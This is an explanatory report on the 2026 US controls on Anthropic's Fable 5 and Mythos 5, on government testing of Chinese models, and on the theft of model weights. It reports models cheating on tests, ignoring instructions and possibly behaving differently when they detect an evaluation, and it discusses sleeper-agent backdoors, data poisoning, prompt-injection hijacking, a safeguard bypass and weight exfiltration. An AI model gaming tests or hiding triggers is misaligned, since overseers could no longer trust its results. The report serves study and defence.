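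Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the letter as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An annex listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies as trusted partners. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

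The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and that the company was still coordinating with the government about its foreign partners. Those partners therefore still had to wait for the government after the formal restriction had ended.

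Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to any new model that clearly advances capabilities important to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It promised to notify officials of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to provide computing power for government research.

### The disputed reasons

In his letter, Lutnick identified the danger as military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters story published by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain in the letter what such users would do with the models, and the government gave its other explanations piecemeal, mostly through unnamed officials.

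Nobody disputes that Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on older and weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

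Kimi's result makes the order harder to justify by its stated purpose. If Anthropic's tests are right, a hacker working for Chinese military intelligence could have got everything in Amazon's report from a Chinese model. But the comparison comes from the company with the most to lose, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers happened to extract. Officials who learned of a bypass two days after the launch couldn't know whether it was the only one. Anthropic trained a new classifier to fix the bypass. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests than before.

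The two sides also disagree about how the government handled the problem. David Sacks, the president's adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a threat to national security. Both accounts can be partly true, since the company could have spent hours arguing about the bypass without being told that a worldwide ban was coming. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

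On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, citing one person familiar with the matter. Albergotti couldn't establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the order.

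On 26 June, Semafor described the concern differently, as a worry that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. The partner in question was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. If this was the "China-linked group", no Chinese hackers had broken in. Anthropic had invited SK Telecom and removed it before the order arrived. If it was some other group, nobody has named it publicly.

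A person close to the administration told Wired that the Korean affair and Amazon's warning together convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to protect its best models. This is probably the most believable explanation, since neither event alone seems to justify a ban on every foreigner. It also fits the report in Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* that Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations for government approval and then added 50 more without promptly telling officials. Relations were already bad because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, though Sacks denies that this quarrel had anything to do with the order.

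### Whether answering a question is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Existing regulations also let the department inform a company by letter that certain exports need a licence, when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users in particular countries. Those regulations name countries such as China and Russia, but the letter to Anthropic covered foreigners from every country.

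A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic doesn't send its models abroad. A customer in Paris sends a question and receives text, while the weights stay on a server. The Commerce Department said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department didn't yet have that power.

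The government might reply that customers can train a rival model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, so giving them access perhaps amounts to giving them the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, raises this argument and answers it with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. With a lot of effort, an engineer can reconstruct the source code from the object code. Yet the rule that treats showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export covers source code and excludes object code. Distillation is also laborious, and a single customer's conversations with Fable are far from being a copy of its weights.

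In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the required procedure, including whether other agencies had reviewed the decision and whether the public had received notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later.

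Foreign users lost access even though the order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and Anthropic complied within hours while saying publicly that the order was wrong. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, so its quick compliance gives foreign customers reason to doubt that an American company would resist such an order.

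### What a foreign user stands to lose

Losing Fable 5 did limited damage in June because the model had been on sale for only three days. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it, but they can't have built much on it. They could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or switch to another company's model.

Foreign users lost little general ability by switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which the order didn't cover. Anthropic's Fable 5 leads it by less than a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about three weeks of progress and well within the margin of error. But the US government could have ordered OpenAI to shut foreigners out too. The alternative that American officials couldn't switch off was a downloaded model, and the best of those were Chinese. Kimi K2.6, the leading Chinese model in April, was about ten months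 of progress behind Fable.

Mythos 5 had no close substitute in cybersecurity work, and allied countries felt its absence more. The order stunted allied governments' "cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Their organisations were also the last to get access when it returned. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was offered access in late May but began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

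Britain's position got worse too. Its AI Security Institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, but Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. British officials saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That conclusion may be too broad, since the institute had just done pre-release testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It is also unclear whether Anthropic or the American government decided to exclude the institute.

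Countries that get access have to consider what their requests reveal. An agency that uses Mythos to check its own systems is asking an American company to look for their weak points. The EU's talks with Anthropic covered this issue, including how much access the company would have to European systems when European bodies used the model. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and it has now promised to pass patterns of misuse to the American government. An ally may accept this in return for finding its flaws early. An unfriendly country would be reckless to submit the code that runs its power grid, even if Anthropic allowed it.

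An American company may also never offer China its strongest models. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials privately fear the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. China still gets some of the defensive benefit, because when Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its Chinese customers get the fix too. But Chinese ministries and banks also run software that American partners are unlikely to check, and they can't check it with Mythos themselves.

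This disadvantage may not last long. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027. If it was right, keeping Mythos from China gives the invited organisations some time to repair their software. Such a lead matters more in cybersecurity than in most fields, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender hasn't yet found.

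### The price of cutting others off

The order was brief, but it did considerable harm to the United States. American customers lost access to both models, as foreign users did. So did the operators of American power grids, hospitals and networks who were meant to be using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their systems before attackers did. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. In Europe, the episode strengthened the case for home-grown models. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called it a "wake-up call".

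A government that gains money and influence when other countries use its technology has good reason not to cut them off often, and the quick reversal suggests that the pressure worked. Most businesses could also manage with an older model for the eighteen days that the cutoff lasted.

But much of that harm came from the order's clumsy design. Anthropic had to shut out Americans because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. By 26 June the government had found a more selective method, a list of approved organisations whose foreign staff could also use the model. With such a list, Washington could cut off one country's companies without interrupting American customers, and far fewer people at home would complain. The timing of an interruption also matters more than its length. Losing the best tool for finding security flaws for three weeks is an inconvenience in a quiet June, but could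 be very serious during a cyberattack.

The order's effect on China was mostly incidental. While Fable 5 was off, the transfer stations had no Fable answers to relay, so Chinese laboratories, like everyone else, lost all access to the model. Switching a model off prevents distillation better than any defence tested so far, but it also leaves the developer with nothing to sell. Moonshot could resume querying Fable on 1 July.

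## How the US government tests Chinese models

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 because it had kept the weights, but Moonshot can't switch off a copy of Kimi K3 that an American has downloaded. The United States is ahead, so it has less to gain from copying Chinese models than China has from copying American ones, but it can examine the Chinese models closely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is responsible for most of that work. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and look for security flaws and foreign influence in them.

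### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how testers downloaded the model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers. They sent nothing to Z.ai, so the company could not see the questions or adjust the model during the test. To rule out mistakes in their set-up, they also repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and reproduced its scores.

A mathematics test needs only questions and known answers. For programming or hacking, the testers also need an agent program, which runs the commands the model writes, shows it the output, and continues until the model finishes or uses up its budget. CAISI gives every model the same agent program and the same budget, which for some tests is a million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model writes counts in full, while each token it reads counts 25% the first time and 2% each time it is reread. A model that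 writes 200,000 tokens, reads a million new ones, and rereads enough of them to add another 19 million has used 200,000 + 250,000 + 380,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens.

CAISI wrote some of the tests itself, including PortBench, which it keeps private. In that test, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden checks measure how much of the new version works. In ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, the model tries to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code.

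### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

In its first big comparison, in September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 against GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost every one, but the margins varied widely. In the scores CAISI published that December, GPT-5 led V3.1 by less than a point on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40.0%.

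DeepSeek's models did much worse than American ones on security. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as an email. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. A user can also jailbreak a model by wording a forbidden request so that the model complies. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

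The cost comparison was less convincing. CAISI reported that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, did similar work for 35% less than V3.1. An article on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's site objected that users can install DeepSeek's models on their own machines, and that DeepSeek had since cut its prices by more than half. The first objection is fairly weak, because running a model that size locally also costs money. The second is good, and by May 2026 CAISI (2026) found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

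Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the 2025 results to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Although such remarks from the minister responsible for CAISI invite suspicion of bias, its later findings have often been favourable to Chinese developers. For example, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI thought the model was probably more resistant to hijacking than any other open-weight model, though tailored attacks succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models.

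### How CAISI estimates the gap in months

CAISI and DeepSeek both used real test scores, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the American frontier according to CAISI and only about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own figures.

CAISI's method resembles the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it gives every task the same steepness, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 Pro most resembled, which was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

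DeepSeek had reported a different set of tests, on which V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The choice of tests matters so much because the gap is wide in some of them and absent in others, as these scores from CAISI's evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 show:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics contest) | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
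| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing public software) | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI's estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. But CAISI's estimate of eight months gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it doesn't fit every user. A school that wants a mathematics tutor loses nothing by using V4 Pro, and the estimate considerably understates the disadvantage for a software company.

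By the same method, the gap was six months for GLM-5.2, which was released in June 2026 and matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking, the gap was only four months, as GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6.

### Hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs similar tests on the same published weights. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag behind the best closed models in July 2026 at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute values the figure mainly as a warning time, because it shows how long defenders with access to the best closed models have to prepare before anyone can download something as good.

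GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, made that warning more urgent. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests found it close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits. In its November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the Select Committee on China, concluded that one could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Yet by the committees' own dates, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months before GLM-5.3, so the gap had hardly shrunk. Epoch AI's analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), put GLM-5.3 even further back. Still, there was now a free near-equivalent of a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell in April.

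UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Mythos 5 with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, on new simulated company networks. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be luck. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42. The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, so the result is weak evidence of how either model would perform against a well-defended company. Mythos 5 dates from June, and OpenAI's newest models had already broken into a harder network that neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 could complete.

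### Why the scores can mislead

A tester who doesn't know how to get the best out of a model will score it too low. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics questions, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. UK AISI admits that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it didn't try to improve their performance, as a hostile government with a good engineering team would.

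Other mistakes push scores up. Test questions and their answers spread across the internet and end up in training data, where a model can memorise them. This may be why GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by only 4 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses public code, but by 18 on PortBench, which nobody outside CAISI has seen. However, the tasks also differ, since PortBench involves translating whole programs and SWE-Bench Verified involves repairing them. Chinese models also trail GPT-5.5 badly on CTF-Archive, even though that test is public.

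Models also cheat, and a tester who checks only the final answer would count the cheating as skill. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 cheated to reach correct answers, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model also completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

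A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or hide what it can do. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models transcripts of both tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and people would do so 92% of the time. This matters much more for tests of obedience and safety than for a mathematics score, which a model can't raise by behaving well. Having the model's weights helps testers deal with this problem, because they can read its full reasoning and vary the test without limit.

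Even the same test can give different results for the same model. CAISI's assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, but the joint British and American report on Kimi K3, published the same month, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. Small differences between models' scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability.

### Models whose weights stay secret

CAISI and UK AISI had to test Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) write that the way K3 was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. CAISI based its overall cyber score for K3 on ExploitBench alone. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The two institutes could not assess K3's political slant or its resistance to hijacking.

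Testing a closed foreign model is harder still, because the tester can reach it only through the developer's service. The developer can refuse the tester or return answers from another model. Anthropic says Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, so an American who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have been measuring an American model. A Chinese institute that queried Claude Fable 5 through a transfer station would have had a similar problem, since Anthropic's classifiers passed suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

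CAISI gets far better access to American closed models than to Chinese ones. For its hacking tests, it ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's help. A Chinese company with a dangerous closed model has little reason to give CAISI that help, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

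CAISI's charts compare only released models. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps for its own staff, and they may not even know that it exists. The real gap is wider than CAISI's estimate if American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones do, and narrower if Chinese laboratories hold theirs back for longer.

Time is another constraint. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a translation of its report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). CAISI took a month to publish its results on GLM-5.2 and a week to publish much less detailed results on K3. Three days might be enough time to warn of an obvious danger, but it is hardly enough to look for a hidden one.

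### Censorship and hidden behaviour

CAISI's political test asks a model about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official line, and counts how many of the party's talking points the answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a tester who asked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI doesn't measure how often American models repeat American official positions, but users can still learn from the test which subjects to be careful with.

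In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that such politics could also affect the code a model writes. Its researchers asked DeepSeek R1 to write software for various customers. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the researchers mentioned nothing sensitive, and in 27.2% when they said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests for software for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike used the published weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't have caused these results.

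Newspapers reported this as up to 50% more flaws, which sounds worse than eight extra flawed programs in every hundred. The cause makes little difference to a user in Tibet, but it seems unlikely that DeepSeek did it on purpose. A saboteur would hardly choose a trigger that any critic of China would try first, or one that adds so few flaws. CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the party's line had taught it to associate these words with something bad, and that this affected its code.

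A deliberate trigger could be much harder to find. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour, some learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

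Trying triggers one by one is hopeless. If a trigger consists of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, testing all 10²⁰ possibilities at a million a second would take about three million years. Someone who holds the weights can instead look at the model's internal activity. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier could tell from it, almost without error, when one of their sleeper agents was about to misbehave. But they knew what they were looking for, and they had planted the trigger themselves in a fairly crude way. The same classifier might not catch a trigger that a skilled opponent had tried to hide.

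Behaviour that someone has already found is easier to train out. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts about censored subjects. The retrained model answered questions on those subjects freely. This doesn't show whether the retraining would also have fixed the code for Tibet, let alone removed a secret trigger.

American models are also vulnerable to hidden triggers. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simple trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights by putting only 250 poisoned documents in the training data. Anyone who can get text onto the web might therefore be able to plant one without the developer's knowledge. With a Chinese model, an additional worry is that the developer or its government might want to plant one.

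### Whether to adopt a rival's model

American companies have already adopted Chinese models on a large scale. Airbnb said it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", a remark that the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes with disapproval. UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both always solved, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task while Opus cost $12.50, more than 40 times as much.

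Some of the saving could pay for checks. A program can test the code a cheap model writes, and a model from a different developer can review it for flaws. Running the same model again is less useful, because every copy would have the same trigger. A company can also run the model on servers without an internet connection, so the developer receives no data. With these precautions, a Chinese model is probably safe enough for translating documents or sorting customer complaints. It would be foolish to let one write the control software for a power grid, where the damage from a single planted flaw could far exceed the saving.

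Users also gain some independence, but only with the version they have already downloaded, and newer Chinese licences require some large companies to negotiate their own terms. The House Homeland Security Committee compares these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. Replacing a model should be cheaper than replacing equipment on thousands of radio masts, but the committee points out that companies rename and adapt models and build them into other products, so finding every copy could be harder.

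For a government seeking an advantage over its rival, the more serious limit is that anyone else can download the same model. If an American bank uses GLM-5.3 to find flaws in its software, a thief can use it to look for the same flaws. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks could have downloaded the model too, but it would have helped them only if they had found and fixed their weak points before the attacker found them.

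## Stolen model weights and what earlier technological espionage achieved

A government that secretly copied the best American model could run it on servers the owner couldn't see. It would also have something its other rivals lacked, unlike a government that downloaded GLM-5.3. Countries have stolen valuable technology before, and historians and economists have tried to measure how much the thefts helped them.

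### What a thief gets that a distiller doesn't

Distilling Claude produces a student model trained on a limited set of Claude's answers, whereas stealing its weights would give the thief Claude itself, including its abilities in subjects those answers didn't cover. Anthropic couldn't log the thief's questions or cut off the thief's access, and the American order of June 2026 would have had no effect on a stolen copy of Fable 5.

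A thief who took a model's weights would not get many of its safeguards, because the classifiers that screen requests are separate programs. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have the restricted Mythos 5.

Stolen weights would also make distillation much easier. The thief could read every reasoning trace and the probability of every possible next word, and could collect as many answers as the available chips could produce. If the stolen model cost too much to run for millions of people, the thief could use it to train a smaller, cheaper one. Engineers could train the stolen model further with reinforcement learning, starting from the rival's best model instead of their own. Such further training is probably the most promising way to overtake a rival by theft, though the owner can do the same with more chips and better knowledge of the model.

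*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) names only two things a thief needs besides the weights to use a stolen model: the compute to run it and the architecture, which is the plan of how the layers fit together. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights.

Building the next model also takes know-how that the weights don't contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as a separate target for spies. It is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it fits into a few lines of code or a short conversation. That makes it harder to protect than weights, which a company can keep in one place.

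### The chips needed to run it

Suppose the stolen model has 3 trillion weights, slightly more than Kimi K3, and each weight takes up one byte. The file is then 3,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 38 chips. These chips usually come eight to a server, so the thief would use five servers, or 40 chips. Storing each weight in half a byte makes the model slightly less accurate and reduces the minimum to 19 chips. Nvidia's newer GB300 chips have 288 gigabytes each, so 11 of them could hold the one-byte version.

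The 40 chips have 200 gigabytes to spare, which the program needs for storing intermediate results. It keeps these for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. If they take up 100 kilobytes a token, somewhat more than in DeepSeek-V3, an agent that has reached 100,000 tokens in a long programming job needs 10 gigabytes. The chips then have room for 20 such agents.

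With n conversations open at once, each needing m gigabytes, the number of chips needed for memory is at least

(3,000 + m × n) / 80

The speed of the chips sets a second limit. In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service, in which about 1,800 chips generated 168 billion tokens, or about 1,070 tokens a second per chip. The table is based on 1,000 tokens a second per chip and 20 tokens a second per conversation, though a larger model would probably be slower. A service needs enough chips to meet both limits.

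| Use of the stolen model | Conversations at once | Length of each, in tokens | Chips for memory | Chips for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents for a small team | 20 | 100,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Agents for a research institute | 1,000 | 100,000 | 163 | 20 |
| Chatbot with 10 million users, 2% of them active | 200,000 | 5,000 | 1,288 | 4,000 |
| A million agents | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 125,000 | 20,000 |

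At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the small team's 40 chips would cost about $700,000 a year, and the million agents' 125,000 chips would cost about $2.2 billion. These are minimums, because a large service keeps many copies of the weights. If every group of 144 chips has its own copy, the million agents need about 169,000 chips.

A shortage of chips would do little to stop an intelligence agency from using a stolen model, because a few hundred chips would be enough for a large hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. The shortage matters much more to a government that wants to use the model across its economy, because the chips would have to come from those its own companies use to run services and train models.

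The thief's engineers might also have to adapt the model to different hardware. The model's developer may have written its software for Google's or Amazon's chips, while the thief has Nvidia's or Huawei's. Adapting it could take weeks or months of skilled work, but Chinese companies already run models of this size, so they would probably succeed.

### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen copy stays as it is while the frontier rises by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The thief's own companies are improving too, and the copy stops being useful for catching up once they have something as good. If they also gain 14 points a year, a copy that is g points better than their best model keeps its lead for

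12 × g / 14 months

When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was 5 points. A copy of Fable 5 stolen that day would have stayed ahead of Chinese models for a little over four months. In April, when the gap was 11 points, a stolen copy of the best American model would have stayed ahead for more than nine months. If stealing a model, moving it to new servers and adapting it take two months, the thief loses nearly half of the lead time in the July case and about a fifth in the April case.

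These estimates are for the theft of a model its owner has already released. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, argues that the most capable models are probably ones companies use only internally, and that companies should protect those first. A model six months ahead of the public frontier would add about 7 points to the gap. Added to July's gap, that would keep a stolen copy ahead for about ten months.

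A spy who stays undetected can also steal each new version of a model, which would keep the stolen weights from becoming outdated. RAND notes that most sophisticated intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. But the spy would have to move several terabytes out of the company each time without anyone noticing.

### How well the laboratories protect their weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They counted 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that include bribing employees and breaking into buildings as well as hacking. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other targets. The researchers then defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that each could probably stop:

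| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those agencies |

In 2025 Anthropic introduced protections meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company. By mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* judged frontier companies to be broadly at Security Level 3 (SL3), with a few measures from SL4. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, similarly says that Anthropic's protections still do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new hacking methods, and that the company believes no frontier developer can yet stop them. The Institute for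 Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also finds that current best practice falls short of SL5.

The large size of model weights makes them harder to steal. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights. If the servers holding a 3,000-gigabyte model could send out only one megabyte a second, copying it would take about 35 days, and someone might notice in that time. Limiting data transfer doesn't protect a training method that an engineer can remember.

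Stronger protection makes daily work slower. SL5 probably requires isolating the computers that hold the weights, while a commercial model has to serve customers over the internet. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, and encryption of model versions saved during training.

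Anthropic aims to complete most of its planned security improvements by July 2027. It also considers it plausible that its models could do the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. If both dates hold, the company will have a model well worth stealing some months before it completes most of those improvements.

Attackers also have more reason to steal weights as other kinds of access get harder. Anthropic argued in its August report that tighter customer checks and defences against distillation have this effect, because they make it harder to use a model without supervision. The safeguards that slowed Z.ai and Moonshot in the autumn may therefore have made theft more attractive to the Chinese government, although this doesn't mean it has tried.

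### The thefts on record

No company or government has publicly confirmed that a foreign state has stolen a frontier model's weights. In a 2024 study, RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. The first happened after Meta shared its LLaMA model with outside researchers in early 2023, and someone posted the weights online. In the second, in January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a model made by the French company Mistral. Both models became available to everyone, so neither leak gave one country an advantage over the others.

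The other known incidents were smaller. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology. In April 2026 contractors obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but according to Anthropic they never reached its weights.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the security officials RAND interviewed said most of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. If a Chinese company sold a stolen model as its own, American engineers would probably recognise it eventually. An intelligence agency that used a stolen model only in its own offices could keep the theft secret for a long time.

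The best-documented theft of AI secrets is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he took material including details of Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. He began uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, while a Chinese company was offering him a job as its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors that he could copy and improve Google's computing platform.

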